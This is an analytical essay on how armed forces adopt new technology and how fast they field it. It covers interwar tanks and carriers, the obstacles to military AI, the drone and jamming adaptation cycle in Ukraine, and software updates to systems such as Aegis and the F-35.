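Scholars also disagree about why one army reorganised in time and the other too late. Small Wars Journal's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* contrasts two explanations. Barry Posen found that civilian leaders impose change from above, mostly in response to threats from other states. Stephen Rosen traces change to competition among officers within a service. In *Winning the Next War* (1994), Rosen stresses that senior officers who want a new way of fighting have to create a career path for younger officers who are good at it.

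The German case supports both explanations. Hitler paid for rearmament and favoured the officers who wanted armoured divisions, but those officers had been developing the idea inside the army for years. France is harder for Posen to explain. The threat was obvious, and in March 1935 the politician Paul Reynaud urged parliament to create a professional armoured force, as the officer Charles de Gaulle had proposed. The army's leaders opposed the plan, and parliament rejected it.

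### Aircraft carriers in three navies

Britain led the world in carrier aviation in 1918. In 1921 a British mission went to Japan and taught Japanese naval airmen much of what the Royal Navy knew. The three main carrier powers, Britain, Japan and the United States, could all afford the ships, so differences in money explain little of how their carrier forces later developed.

| Navy | First flat-deck carrier | Who controlled the aircraft between the wars | Aircraft on a carrier of about 1940 |
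|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | *Argus*, 1918 | Mainly the air force, until 1939 | 36 (*Illustrious*) |
| Japan | *Hōshō*, 1922 | The navy | about 72 (*Shōkaku*) |
| United States | *Langley*, 1922 | The navy | about 80 (*Yorktown*) |

In April 1918 the British government merged the army's and navy's air services into the Royal Air Force, which gave priority to land-based bombers. When the navy regained full control of its aircraft in 1939, most of them were outdated and few of its senior officers had flying experience. The carrier *Illustrious* held few aircraft partly because her designers gave up hangar space for armour. Britain still used its carrier aircraft effectively in November 1940, when 21 biplanes from *Illustrious* put three Italian battleships out of action in Taranto harbour.

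Rear Admiral William Moffett ran the US Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics from 1921 to 1933. A 1926 law reserved command of carriers for officers qualified in aviation, so a young pilot could hope to become a captain. During an exercise in January 1929, the carrier *Saratoga* left the main fleet and launched about 70 aircraft in a mock attack on the Panama Canal. The fleet had more than a decade to learn from such exercises before it had to fight.

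The American case fits Rosen's explanation well, although Congress passed the law that Moffett needed. In Britain, civilian intervention had both good and bad results. The navy lost its lead because of the 1918 merger, but the air force that the merger created won the Battle of Britain in 1940, after ministers had pressed it to buy more fighters. Posen treats British air defence as one of his main examples of successful civilian pressure.

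Japan grouped its carriers into a single striking force in April 1941, and that December six of them attacked Pearl Harbor with about 350 aircraft. But the Japanese navy trained only a few pilots to a very high standard and kept them in combat until many had died, while the Americans sent experienced pilots home to teach. In the Battle of the Philippine Sea in June 1944, Japan lost more than 300 aircraft in two days, many of them flown by poorly trained crews. Radar, newer fighters and greater numbers also helped the Americans, but better aircraft designs alone would not have given Japan the instructors it lacked.

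### Technologies that change everything slowly

Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue in *Engines of Power* that *general-purpose technologies* such as electricity strengthen armed forces late, through many separate applications and through higher industrial output. Tanks and carriers each had a few military uses, but general-purpose technologies have uses almost everywhere. They also keep improving and need changes in other technologies to work well.

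Electricity gave armed forces radio, searchlights and centrally controlled guns, which all required new skills, rather than the death rays many people expected around 1900. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. In 1942 Britain created a corps to maintain and repair electrical and mechanical equipment, and by May 1945 it had 158,000 members.

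Ding and Dafoe contrast radio with submarines, which they think affected naval power after a fairly short delay, but their own dates make the contrast less sharp. The US Navy introduced the first modern submarine in 1900, and the leading navies all had substantial fleets by 1913. British ships first carried radio in 1900, and the Royal Navy had a global network, though a patchy one, by 1914. The clearer difference is that radio also mattered to other services, which were still working out how to use it decades later. The German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938.

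If engineers use AI to design a missile, the missile may fit existing squadrons as easily as the last one did, and the long delay that Ding and Dafoe describe mostly affects design offices and factories. A force that puts AI into its weapons and headquarters has to retrain far more people.

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz considered the possibility that commercial AI would spread quickly and narrow the gap between armed forces. Ding and Dafoe disagree, arguing that a force needs a strong civilian industry to use a general-purpose technology fully. Russia was the first to jam enemy radio in combat, in 1904, but it took until 1930 to generate as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910. By the same reasoning, a country that obtains a good AI design model may still lack the engineers and suppliers to use the model's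 designs.

### Barriers in the US military

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups, using autonomous drones as his example:

1. technical problems
2. cultural inertia
3. bureaucratic processes
4. political obstacles
5. industrial challenges
6. testing and evaluation
7. integration into units
8. the need for human oversight

The procurement, factory and testing barriers would delay almost any new weapon. Culture, integration and oversight affect what happens after delivery.

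His best example is the Army's attempt to pair Apache attack helicopters with Shadow drones. According to its commander, a task force that combined Apaches with drones in Iraq in 2006 raised its mission success rate from 80 to as much as 95 percent. From 2014 the Army put Shadows into Apache units permanently, and the results were poor. The drone took a long time to launch and could not fly in weather that the Apache could handle. Helicopter crews were too busy to deal with its faults, although infantry brigades had found the same drone useful for watching the enemy.

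Some units left their Shadow drones at home when they went to war, but the Army kept the programme going until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Steckler's squadron won an award as the top aviation battalion, partly for continuing to pair the drones with helicopters. He blames a culture that rewards officers for reporting success and gives junior leaders no good way to report failure. Faster design could have produced a drone better suited to the helicopter, but only if the Army had admitted it needed one.

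New equipment can also arrive without instructions on how to fight with it. Replicator, the Pentagon's rapid drone programme, did not include new doctrine or organisation for the units that received its drones. During the fighting with the Houthis in 2024, a US warship captain put off installing a finished AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat.

Oversight can limit a new system's benefit even when crews trust it. Pilots told Steckler that they waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Finding a target ten seconds sooner makes little difference if the crew then waits an hour for permission.

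### What the opponent does in reply

Weisiger argues that people overestimate how much even AGI would help in war, because opponents adapt. Opponents avoid predictable behaviour, so even a perfect planner would sometimes lose. They also build defences against the systems that hurt them most and concentrate their fire on those systems. A force would have to keep replacing its best systems, and the rate of resupply would limit its gains.

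If a force receives *d* drones a month and loses a share *l* of its stock each month, the stock settles at about *d*/*l*. With 300 deliveries a month and monthly losses of 30 percent, that is 1,000 drones. A design that cuts losses to 20 percent raises the stock to 1,500, while an enemy countermeasure that raises losses to 60 percent reduces it to 500. Design therefore matters in such a war, but partly because it can restore stock lost to the opponent's latest change.

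The opponent usually starts preparing its response when it first sees the weapon. Britain sent its first 49 tanks into battle in September 1916 but did not attack with several hundred at once until November 1917, which gave Germany 14 months to study them. If a force first uses a new weapon with one trained unit and then needs nine months to train the rest, and the opponent needs a year to develop a counter, the whole force will have the full advantage for only three months. Training more units before the first use would lengthen that period, but finishing the design two years earlier would not.

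Weisiger reasons from the general history of war, mostly between well-matched forces, so his argument applies less to unequal opponents. He accepts that the gap between forces that use AI well and those unprepared for modern battle would grow, and he cites the Iraq War as a warning to unprepared forces. His argument also assumes the opponent can respond in time. If AI let the leader introduce new weapons faster than opponents could understand them, the leader could stay ahead for longer, provided its own units could learn each version just as fast.

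### Whether war or autonomy removes the delay

A common objection is that forces learn far more quickly in war, as Ukraine has. Steckler largely agrees. He expects a total war with a country such as China to remove political obstacles first and speed up procurement soon afterwards. Commanders would cling to familiar methods until the fighting showed that those methods didn't work, as Ukrainian leaders did when they initially resisted small attack drones.

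But he doubts that urgency would be enough. During the Second World War, the United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete, and lost more of the planes to engine problems than to enemy fire. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the Army and Marine Corps took several years to start serious work on new doctrine for fighting insurgents. Rosen also found wartime innovation harder than it looks. A force has little time to gather information and retrain while it is fighting. Much of what it does well in a war therefore comes from work it started in peacetime.

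A better argument for autonomy is that a weapon that flies itself needs less skill from its users. US Army operators of larger drones need at least a year of schooling, while the Army's new course on small attack drones lasts three weeks and some Marine courses last only two days. Ukrainian soldiers say that a pilot who steers a drone through its camera needs about three months to become minimally effective, so the short American courses may not be enough. AI can replace some of that skill. Steckler cites a CSIS estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their target from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent.

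Ukraine nevertheless trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. Steckler also expects large autonomous fleets to need more engineers, maintainers and mission planners, even if each drone needs fewer pilots. Units still have to keep drones out of the way of aircraft and artillery, and to share radio frequencies with their own jammers. Autonomy probably shortens operator training a great deal, but shortens training for the whole unit much less.

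If a weapon is easy to use, rivals can easily use it too. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, Horowitz says that many countries now have at least simple versions of the drones and precise weapons seen in Ukraine, and that this could transform the military balance. Weapons that are easy to adopt may therefore be fielded sooner but give a shorter advantage.

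### Signs that a force is ready

An assessor can first check whether the weapon is permanently assigned to named units that have exercised with it for a year or more. Such a weapon is much closer to being a fielded capability than one brought to units only for demonstrations. France's heavy armoured divisions would have looked impressive on a list of units in April 1940, but their formation dates would have shown that they had had little time to train.

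The number of trainers sets how fast the rest of the force can learn to use the weapon. Suppose a school has 100 instructors, each teaching ten students per three-month course. It needs 30 months to train 10,000 operators. If it keeps 100 graduates of the first course as extra instructors, it needs only 18, assuming that new graduates teach as well as the original staff. A service that sends every graduate straight to the front will probably take longer to train the whole force.

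Written tactics are useful evidence if units have tested them against an opponent who jams, hides and changes methods. It also helps to know whether officers who specialise in the new weapon get promoted, as American naval aviators could after 1926, and whether exercises ever lead a service to change or drop a system.

Maintenance is less visible, so it helps to ask how many weapons work on an average day, how long a broken one waits for parts, and how many mechanics have qualified. A defence company told Steckler that the catapults that launch some larger drones in Ukraine consistently break after about 20 launches. A unit that flies ten missions a day from one catapult would need to repair or replace it every two days, however good the drone is.

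Perhaps the best sign of whether forces can use a weapon is whether units take it with them when they have a choice. Years before the Army ended the Shadow programme, the Apache company that left its Shadows behind had concluded that other aircraft in the war zone were more reliable.

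## Judging drone and jamming adaptation in Ukraine

Ukrainian soldiers also reject equipment that does not work for them, but they can often get something better within weeks. Their drone and jamming contest with Russia is the best-documented case of weapons going from idea to use that quickly. As Andriy Zagorodnyuk wrote in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026), technological competition now defines the war more than territorial gains do.

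### From radio control to fibre-optic cable

In the spring of 2022, Ukrainian soldiers used small commercial drones, mostly Mavics from the Chinese company DJI, to spot Russian columns 8 to 10 km away. Russia answered with large jammers on trucks. By autumn the Ukrainians had added signal amplifiers, remote antennas and second batteries, which extended the drones' range to 10.5 km. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) traces these steps partly from interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, drone makers and officials.

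*First-person-view (FPV) drones*, which a pilot steers into a target while watching video from the drone's camera, appeared in the war in early 2023. Ukraine turned to them because it was short of artillery shells, according to its National Security and Defence Council in *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026).

A radio-controlled drone needs one link for the pilot's commands and another for the video. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, so the drone stops receiving commands or the pilot loses the picture. During 2023 jammers shrank from systems weighing several tons to devices of 1 to 30 kg that a soldier or a vehicle could carry. Specialists listened for the frequencies drones used and tuned jammers to them. Drone makers then moved to new frequencies, and the jamming crews retuned their jammers to match.

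A fibre-optic drone sends and receives its commands and video through a thin cable that it unreels as it flies, so it has no radio link to jam and no radio signal to detect. Ukraine began experimenting with these drones in 2022 but struggled to make many. Russia saw the technology and increased production from November 2024. Its fibre-optic drones usually fly 10 to 25 km, though some reportedly reach 50 or even 65 km. The cable makes a drone heavier, slower and harder to control, but according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, such drones have severely limited the effect of electronic warfare.

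Defenders have mostly responded with physical methods, such as hanging nets over supply roads, shooting at the drones and hunting the pilots, who have to stay still while flying. Watling (2025) describes in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* how these methods have pushed pilots back from the front and shortened their effective reach. Most FPV kills now happen within 3 km either side of the forward Ukrainian positions.

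Automatic terminal guidance is another way around jamming. The pilot marks a target in the video, and software steers the drone through the last part of the flight even if the radio link fails. Steckler's figures, cited in the previous section, suggest that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets several times over. Ukrainian operators gave Watling a less favourable view. One weapons officer said his pilots would never use this "pixel lock" if they could keep the video feed, because it made them far less effective against most targets. Both accounts can be right, because the software does better than a pilot who has lost the signal but worse than a skilled pilot with a clear picture. Watling's operators thought it most useful against air defence systems, other drones and jamming antennas, which have regular outlines.

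Ukraine developed interceptor drones in a separate contest over long-range attack drones. Russia's Shahed-type drones cost up to $50,000 each, while many of the missiles that could stop them cost millions. On 7 September 2025 Russia launched 805 attack drones and decoys in a single operation. Ukraine could not afford to shoot them down with missiles, so its firms built small, fast drones to hit them in the air. By early 2026 these firms were making up to 1,000 interceptors a day, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal.

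The Strategist's *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025) reported that Russia was already responding to interceptors by mass-producing Supercam reconnaissance drones with detectors that sense an approaching interceptor and trigger an automatic evasive turn.

### How long an advantage lasts

The Strategist put the service life of a new battlefield technology at about seven months in 2022, five or six in 2023, three or four in 2024, and four to six weeks by early 2025. It did not explain how service life was measured, so the downward trend is more believable than the exact numbers.

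Other estimates rest on expert judgement. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at CNA, surveyed both sides' technology and concluded that they developed new drones and defences in cycles of two weeks to three months. David Kirichenko, a war correspondent, told CEPA that the cycle usually lasted a few months and sometimes a few weeks. In Fortune (2026), the retired American general David Petraeus said that software updates arrived in less than a week and hardware changes every few weeks.

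Petraeus counted how often developers change a product, which they may do even when they have not lost an advantage, while Bendett and Kirichenko described how long it takes to develop a measure or its counter. Watling's method is the best documented. He visited Ukrainian brigades repeatedly, interviewed people at several levels of command and reviewed battle data, but he did not give a figure for the cycle.

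New kinds of weapon have also appeared much more slowly than the estimates in weeks suggest. The FPV drone arrived less than a year after the Mavic proved useful, and nearly two more years passed before fibre-optic drones entered large-scale production. The estimates in weeks probably apply to changes to a drone that units already fly, such as a new frequency, antenna or piece of software.

### Why the loop is so short

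An FPV drone costs a few hundred dollars and consists mostly of hobby drone-racing parts, including a frame, four motors, a flight controller, a camera, a radio and a battery. A technician can replace a jammed radio with one on another frequency without redesigning the rest, whereas changing the radio in a missile could require new flight tests.

Some brigades have their own research and development workshops, where technicians can adapt drones using pilots' reports. Watling thinks foreign companies should pay for these workshops in return for their data, because no other source would be as fast or accurate. An article for the Council on Foreign Relations quotes two economists who describe soldiers, start-ups, volunteers and government agencies as a single system in which a prototype can reach the front within weeks.

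Combat also replaces much of the testing that slows the development of larger weapons. A drone brigade could fly the 16 missions from the earlier reliability calculation in a day, against real jamming. A failed prototype costs the unit a few hundred dollars in parts, and the pilot is usually several kilometres away.

New weapons and equipment in Ukraine still need approval, but the process is quick. The defence ministry approved 1,526 new models for purchase in the first eight months of 2026, about six a day, according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). Some products take much longer. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs the volunteer organisation Dignitas Ukraine, told The Strategist that her group spent nine months getting approval for a mobile drone repair workshop, although the group had written the approval criteria itself.

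Brigades can also use public money to order the drones they want through online platforms. Pilots earn points for destroying targets, with more points for valuable ones such as enemy drone pilots. A maker whose drones stop working therefore loses orders quickly.

Units may buy a smaller share of drones than many accounts suggest. DOT-Chain Defence, one of the platforms they order through, opened in late July 2025 and had delivered 200,000 drones by late December, according to Zadorozhnyy (2025), in *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones*. The central procurement agency supplied 2.4 million FPV drones that year, mostly through direct contracts with manufacturers. At its early pace, the platform would deliver 480,000 drones in a full year, equal to 16 percent of the 3 million FPV drones that the forces expected in 2025. Charities, and units using their own funds, buy additional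 drones. The platform's orders may still influence the central agency, because they show which models soldiers prefer.

Letting many buyers choose among many makers had also produced a "zoo" of incompatible systems by 2025, The Strategist reported. Each extra type needs its own spare parts and training, and a pilot who moves to another unit may have to learn new equipment.

### Production and Chinese parts

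Drone totals vary with what people count. Zadorozhnyy reported the defence minister's figure for FPV drones reaching the forces, while the Australian Army Research Centre and the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, gave figures for production. TechRadar's *L'Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque* (2026) collected estimates that include other types of drone. For 2026, RBC-Ukraine's *Мільйони дронів за рік* (2026) also reported a January speech by a deputy defence minister, and UA.News reported a later interview with Yegor Firsov, a serviceman and former member of parliament.

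| Country and year | What the figure counts | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2025 | FPV drones reaching the forces | 3 million | Defence minister |
| Ukraine, 2025 | FPV drones produced | 4.5 million | Australian Army Research Centre |
| Ukraine, 2025 | Aerial and naval drones produced | about 4 million | Analysts, in TechRadar |
| Russia, 2025 | FPV drones produced | about 2 million | Institute for the Study of War |
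| Russia, yearly rate reported in 2026 | Drones produced | 1.2–1.8 million | Ukrainian intelligence, in TechRadar |
| Ukraine, 2026 | Drones, forecast | 5–6 million | TechRadar |
| Ukraine, 2026 | Drones, planned | more than 7 million | Deputy defence minister |
| Ukraine, 2026 | FPV drones, planned | 8–9 million | Firsov |

The best estimate of Ukrainian FPV drone production in 2025 is probably 3 million. The Institute for the Study of War also put production close to that number, and the Australian estimate that Ukrainian forces used more than 200,000 a month implies at least 2.4 million a year. The 4.5 million figure may be the number the government hoped to buy.

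The higher figures for 2026 look more like production capacity than output. By October, contracts for FPV drones exceeded the total for 2025 by 54 percent, according to UA.News' *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense has increased its drone purchases by 300%* (2026). If the 2025 contracts roughly matched the 2.4 million drones delivered, the 2026 contracts cover about 3.7 million. In that case, output would reach 8 million only if other buyers ordered more than the central agency did. Kostiuk and colleagues found that the government could afford only about a third of what the country's arms makers could produce.

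Deliveries have also grown more slowly than orders. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reported that the agency had contracted for 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, while deliveries were almost 3.7 times as high. That is an increase of about 270 percent, not the headline's 370 percent, and it covers one agency's deliveries rather than national production.

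Both sides depend on China for chips, magnets, motors and batteries. Nearly all Ukrainian drones relied on Chinese components in the first year of the war, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, but the share had fallen to about 38 percent by 2025. China could still slow Ukrainian production by restricting exports, and a motor assembled in Ukraine may still contain Chinese magnets. Steckler concluded that alternatives to Chinese components do not yet exist for large-scale production in the United States.

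### What faster design would add

The history of fibre-optic drones suggests that design was not the main limit. Ukraine was testing them about two years before Russia increased production, yet Russia got the first large benefit. Vitaliy Goncharuk, former chair of a Ukrainian government committee on AI, told The Strategist that "innovation is not the decisive factor" and that the real competition was in producing more.

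Suppose a new radio takes two weeks to design and four weeks to make, deliver and teach to pilots. If AI made the design ten times faster, the total would fall from six weeks to 4.2, making the whole process about 1.4 times faster. That is a larger speedup than for a typical missile in the earlier calculations.

Suppose the enemy needs six weeks to counter the new radio once it appears, and factories need eight weeks to equip every unit at a steady pace. Over those six weeks, while the radio still works well, an average of 37.5 percent of units would have it. If factories could equip every unit in four weeks, the average would be 67 percent. Finishing the design earlier would start the six weeks sooner but raise neither average. Faster design would help most after the enemy counters the radio, because the next version could follow sooner.

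Most public accounts of AI in this war describe software aboard drones or in headquarters. Kostiuk and colleagues found that AI mainly helps with recognising targets, navigating and sorting data, while people keep control of decisions to kill. Ukrainian programmers very probably use AI coding tools, as programmers elsewhere do, but there is little published evidence that these tools have brought a particular drone or jammer to the front sooner.

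The closest example concerns jamming signals. Kostiuk and colleagues describe a move towards recording the enemy's transmissions and using software to generate many signals, each tailored to disrupt a particular system, so that a jammer needs less power. That would automate real design work, but they present it as a trend and do not measure how much time it saves. Such software also need not involve the kind of AI that now writes code.

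### Gains that both sides copy

Watling found that Russia had reduced Ukraine's advantage by copying Ukrainian drone tactics. RBC-Ukraine reported copying in the other direction, with a Czech company and volunteers supplying Ukraine with fibre-optic drones based on technology from captured Russian ones.

The same thing seems to have happened with long-range drones. At the start of 2026 Ukraine was striking oil refineries deep inside Russia, but by the middle of the year its advantage was shrinking. In razomua.media's *Why Ukraine's Advantage in Long-Range Drones Is Melting Away* (2026), Valentyn Badrak, who directs a Ukrainian military research centre, says that Russia competes by copying and scaling and that it has the larger industry for it.

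Drones caused under 10 percent of casualties in 2022 and more than 70 percent by 2025, but the front has not moved in proportion, partly because cheap drones help a defender more than an attacker. Ukrainian drones cover a belt about 30 km deep, where troops can hardly gather for an attack unseen. Russian soldiers often advance in groups of two to five.

Adaptation has still affected the course of the fighting. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (August 2025) concluded that new Russian drone methods were helping Russian forces advance on important towns by striking the area just behind the Ukrainian front. In 2026 the Russian advance largely stalled. Kyiv Independent (2026) credited Ukrainian drones and better methods against small groups of infiltrating soldiers, and added that Russia was losing more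 men than it could recruit. For a smaller army, stopping an advance is a large effect, even if the map hardly changes. But Russia had also weakened its infantry by training it poorly, so drones were not the only cause of the stall.

Sea drones had a clearer effect. Between 2022 and 2025, Ukraine went from single raids by explosive boats to planned attacks by several groups of boats. Together with missiles and aerial drones, they disabled or destroyed about a third of Russia's pre-war Black Sea Fleet, according to Kostiuk and colleagues. Russia moved its main ships away from Crimea, and Ukraine resumed some of its grain exports. Warships are expensive and slow to replace, so the Russian navy could not absorb losing them the way an army absorbs losing drones. Russia's naval defences have since improved, and the port of Novorossiysk is now a difficult target.

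Some of the largest gains on land come from better tactics. Watling describes Ukrainian units that spend days finding and cutting off an enemy position before they attack, using drones, mines, artillery, jamming and armour together. Two commanders estimated that successful attacks of this kind lost about 5 percent of the force in good terrain and 10 percent in bad, against up to 50 percent for failed attacks without the method. Two commanders are a small sample, and comparing successful attacks with failed ones exaggerates the method's effect. The method uses equipment that Ukraine already has, but many units lack the training to apply it, and better drones would not fix that.

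How fast Ukraine adapts also depends on who is in charge. Mykhailo Fedorov, a leading advocate of military technology, lost his post as defence minister in 2026 after a clash with the commander-in-chief. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reported fears that his removal would weaken what it called Ukraine's "fragile innovation advantage".

### Whether the pattern transfers

Ukraine offers the best test of whether urgency can shorten the development of larger weapons, because it develops missiles and drones under the same government, against the same enemy and with the same urgency. Yet Watling found that Ukraine struggled to make munitions powerful or accurate enough for all the targets behind the front. He urged its partners to send guided rockets and laser-guided shells, and to share guidance technology for Ukrainian cruise missiles. A drone can carry a bigger warhead, but it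 then costs more and is easier to shoot down.

Ukrainian forces received nearly 15,000 ground robots in 2025, three times as many as the year before, and use them to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. But Kostiuk and colleagues describe the robots as still in testing, because operators lose contact with them behind hills or under trees and enemy drones spot them easily. Quick iteration has produced many models but has not solved the communication problem.

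The quick adaptation loop therefore seems to work only for products that are cheap, made of standard parts, expendable and usable in small numbers from the first day. Small boats can meet these conditions. Destroyers and fighter aircraft do not, though their crews may be able to change some of the software or attach cheap drones to them.

In peacetime, a force can train against its own jammers, but it cannot know how closely they resemble the enemy's. Stockpiled drones also go out of date. If a radio stays useful for six weeks, a drone bought two years before a war would have a radio about 17 generations old when the war began. A sensible reserve would contain frames, motors and batteries, with radios and software added late, and would need factories and technicians who could make the changes. The batteries would still need replacing as they aged.

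Western analysts disagree about how much NATO should copy from Ukraine. Watling doubts that NATO forces preparing to retake ground in 2028 should adopt the practices of Ukrainian units holding a long front in 2025. Justin Bronk, also of RUSI, warned in a paper covered by Forces News that relying on drones would suit Russia, whose defences against them he considers the best in the world. Kostiuk and colleagues think playing drones down is more dangerous, and urge NATO to train operators and engineers early because training cannot be shortened.

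Allies can meanwhile use some of what Ukraine learns as it adapts. Britain has signed a deal for Ukrainian battlefield data to help develop AI drone swarms, and the Pentagon has ordered 1,320 FPV drones from a Ukrainian maker under its Drone Dominance programme. Data and drones both go out of date, so this works only while Ukrainian units are still fighting and sharing what they learn with allies.

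## Judging weapons that change through software

Ukrainian technicians can quickly design a change to a drone's radio frequency, but somebody still has to make the new radios and get them to the pilots. A change that consists only of code or data needs no manufacturing, so it is almost fielded once the design is finished. AI is therefore most likely to bring a military function into use sooner when that function is defined by software.

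### What belongs in this class

Electronic warfare libraries are probably the simplest example. An aircraft's warning receiver or jammer compares the signals it picks up with a stored list of known radars, and each entry sets the warning to display or the jamming to use. If the enemy changes a radar's signal, the entry no longer matches. The force then has to record the new signal, work out which radar sent it, write a new entry, test it in a laboratory and load it onto the aircraft. Writing the entry takes little time, but recording the signal is often the hard part because an enemy can save some signals for wartime.

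Combat-system code turns radar returns into tracks of approaching objects and helps crews assign missiles to them. Drone autonomy software recognises targets or steers the drone, if the drone's processor is fast enough. Planning software, such as the P-8 squadron's tool, runs on ordinary computers.

Cyber tools, including the kind Mitre imagined as a wonder weapon, do not need a factory either. But a tool usually depends on detailed knowledge of one network, which faster coding does not supply, and the tool may stop working when the network's owner updates a program.

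### One update, from fault report to use

The US Navy has described how it updated Aegis, the combat system that links a warship's radar, computers and missiles, while fighting the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. In October 2023 the destroyer *Carney* shot down three cruise missiles launched from Yemen, and a Navy centre for surface warfare tactics began a round-the-clock watch to support the ships. Navy Times' *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (2024) explains what happened after each engagement.

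The crew sent an account of the engagement and data from the ship's radars, sensors and combat system. Specialists ashore then looked for anything that had gone wrong. According to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, Vice Admiral Brendan McLane said retrieving and analysing the data took about 40 days for the first engagement, but 48 hours and "a few more" by January 2025. Crews no longer had to send physical tapes around the world.

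The specialists could address many problems without new code by telling the crew to set up the radar differently, for example to look for objects at certain speeds. A senior commander told Defense One (2025) that the crew of the destroyer *Stockdale* used analysis from shore to make such adjustments at least three times in the six to nine hours before the ship sailed into danger.

When a problem did need new code, the Navy's engineers and Lockheed Martin, which makes Aegis, wrote the change. The *Abraham Lincoln* carrier group tested one set of changes before the Navy sent them to ships in the Middle East. Someone also had to certify that the combat system was still safe to use in combat. Military software also generally needs an authorisation to operate, granted by an official who accepts the risk of running it on a network. The Navy could then send the update to ships at sea instead of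 waiting until they returned to port for maintenance.

Captain Matt Erdner, who managed the Aegis missile defence programme, said that fixes took between two weeks and three months to reach the fleet, according to Aviation Week's *MDA, US Navy rapidly updating Aegis following Middle East attacks* (2024). Deployed ships got them first. Lockheed Martin (2025), the vendor, claimed in a sponsored article that one small update went from a stated need to certified software "in a matter of days".

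Retrieving the data was probably the slowest step when the fighting began. Once retrieval took only two days, testing and certification were probably the slowest, although the Navy has not published a breakdown. By January 2025, the Navy had used this analysis loop 55 times in 15 months, or about once every eight days, according to Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025). The count includes tactical advice, so there were fewer software releases.

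Different ships also run different versions of Aegis. In CSIS's *Operations in the Red Sea* (2024), Rear Admiral Fred Pyle said the Navy had about five major versions, down from 12 when he was a lieutenant, and wanted to have only one. Until it does, engineers may have to adapt and retest each fix for every version.

The Navy has also built a copy of Aegis that runs on small computers beside the real system. New code can process live sensor data there without controlling any weapons, and the crew switches to it once there is enough evidence that it works. It is unclear how much ships in the Red Sea used this method. In *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance* (Taylor, 2026), the admiral in charge of the Navy's combat systems credited automated testing and similar virtual systems with speeding up updates during the war with Iran.

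### Kessel Run

Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that started by pairing its own programmers with commercial engineers, is the best-known American attempt to write military software the way technology companies do. One of its first products was Jigsaw, a tool for planning refuelling flights over the Middle East. It was in use after 120 days and cost about $1.5 million, according to DVIDS's *Changing The Story*.

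Before the Jigsaw planning software, five or six people spent eight hours or more a day moving magnets on a whiteboard. Afterwards one or two people needed two or three hours, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, and better plans saved fuel worth $750,000 to $1 million a week. An officer at Kessel Run said the Air Force had recovered the cost of the software in a single week, though the fuel savings alone would have taken about two weeks to cover it.

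Replacing an existing system took much longer. Operations centres use a core program to write the daily orders that assign every aircraft its mission. In November 2020 the centre responsible for the Middle East asked for Kessel Run's replacement for that program, even if it caused "some initial pain", and had it installed that December, according to Katz and Ising (2021). The centre first built and flew its orders without the old program on 20 November 2022, almost two years after installation, according to Kessel Run's *AFCENT's 609th AOC shifts to user-focused software suite*.

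Jigsaw replaced a whiteboard, so it had few connections to other systems and no old functions to preserve. The core program had connections to other systems and old functions to preserve, and flights had to continue while programmers rebuilt it. The Air Force has 21 air operations centres, and Kessel Run has been adding its software to them in increments. The Air Force now wants to award a contract in June 2027 for a new generation of the centres (Easley, 2026, *Air Force launches program to modernize Air Operations Centers*).

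### The F-35's upgrades

Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3) gives the F-35 fighter a new central processor, more memory and new cockpit displays. It is the basis for Block 4, a larger set of upgrades to weapons and sensors. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) describes years of cost growth and delays in this work.

The Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35s for a year because an upgrade to the jet was not ready. It resumed in July 2024 with reduced software that initially allowed only training flights. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Narrows F-35 Upgrades to Stabilize Schedule as Costs and Shortages Rise* reports that managers told auditors the processor's design had matured only by July 2025. Unstable software and an unfinished sensor were still delaying the work.

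Lockheed Martin announced in June 2025 that it had finished a combat-capable version of the F-35's TR-3 software. GAO expected combat-capable deliveries to begin in 2026, three years late (Defense One, 2025). The company may have been right that it had met its contract, but pilots still could not take the jets into combat. DOT&E found that no combat-capable TR-3 aircraft arrived in fiscal year 2025, according to The Aviationist's *DOT&E Says No Combat-Capable TR-3-Configured F-35s Were Delivered in FY2025* (2026).

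The F-35's Block 4 upgrade was supposed to add 66 capabilities by 2026, and the list later grew by more than a dozen. The date slipped to 2029, and a 2024 review found that most of the upgrades would not start arriving until the mid-2030s. *Pentagon cuts back F-35 upgrades to slow schedule slips* (Air Force Times, 2025) reported that officials then kept only the upgrades they could deliver from 2031 at the earliest. Some of the others need a more powerful engine that won't be ready until about 2033, so faster coding would not bring them forward.

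### The GPS control system that never took over

The Next Generation Operational Control System (OCX) was new ground software and equipment for commanding the GPS satellites. It was originally due in 2016, and an earlier projection put its cost at $3.7 billion, according to Breaking Defense's *Space Force kills OCX GPS ground control system, citing insurmountable challenges* (2026). In January 2026 the Space Force, which runs the satellites, put the spending so far at $6.27 billion. Bloomberg Government's *More Problems Found in RTX's GPS Satellite Control System* (2026) put the cost of the whole programme at $7.6 billion.

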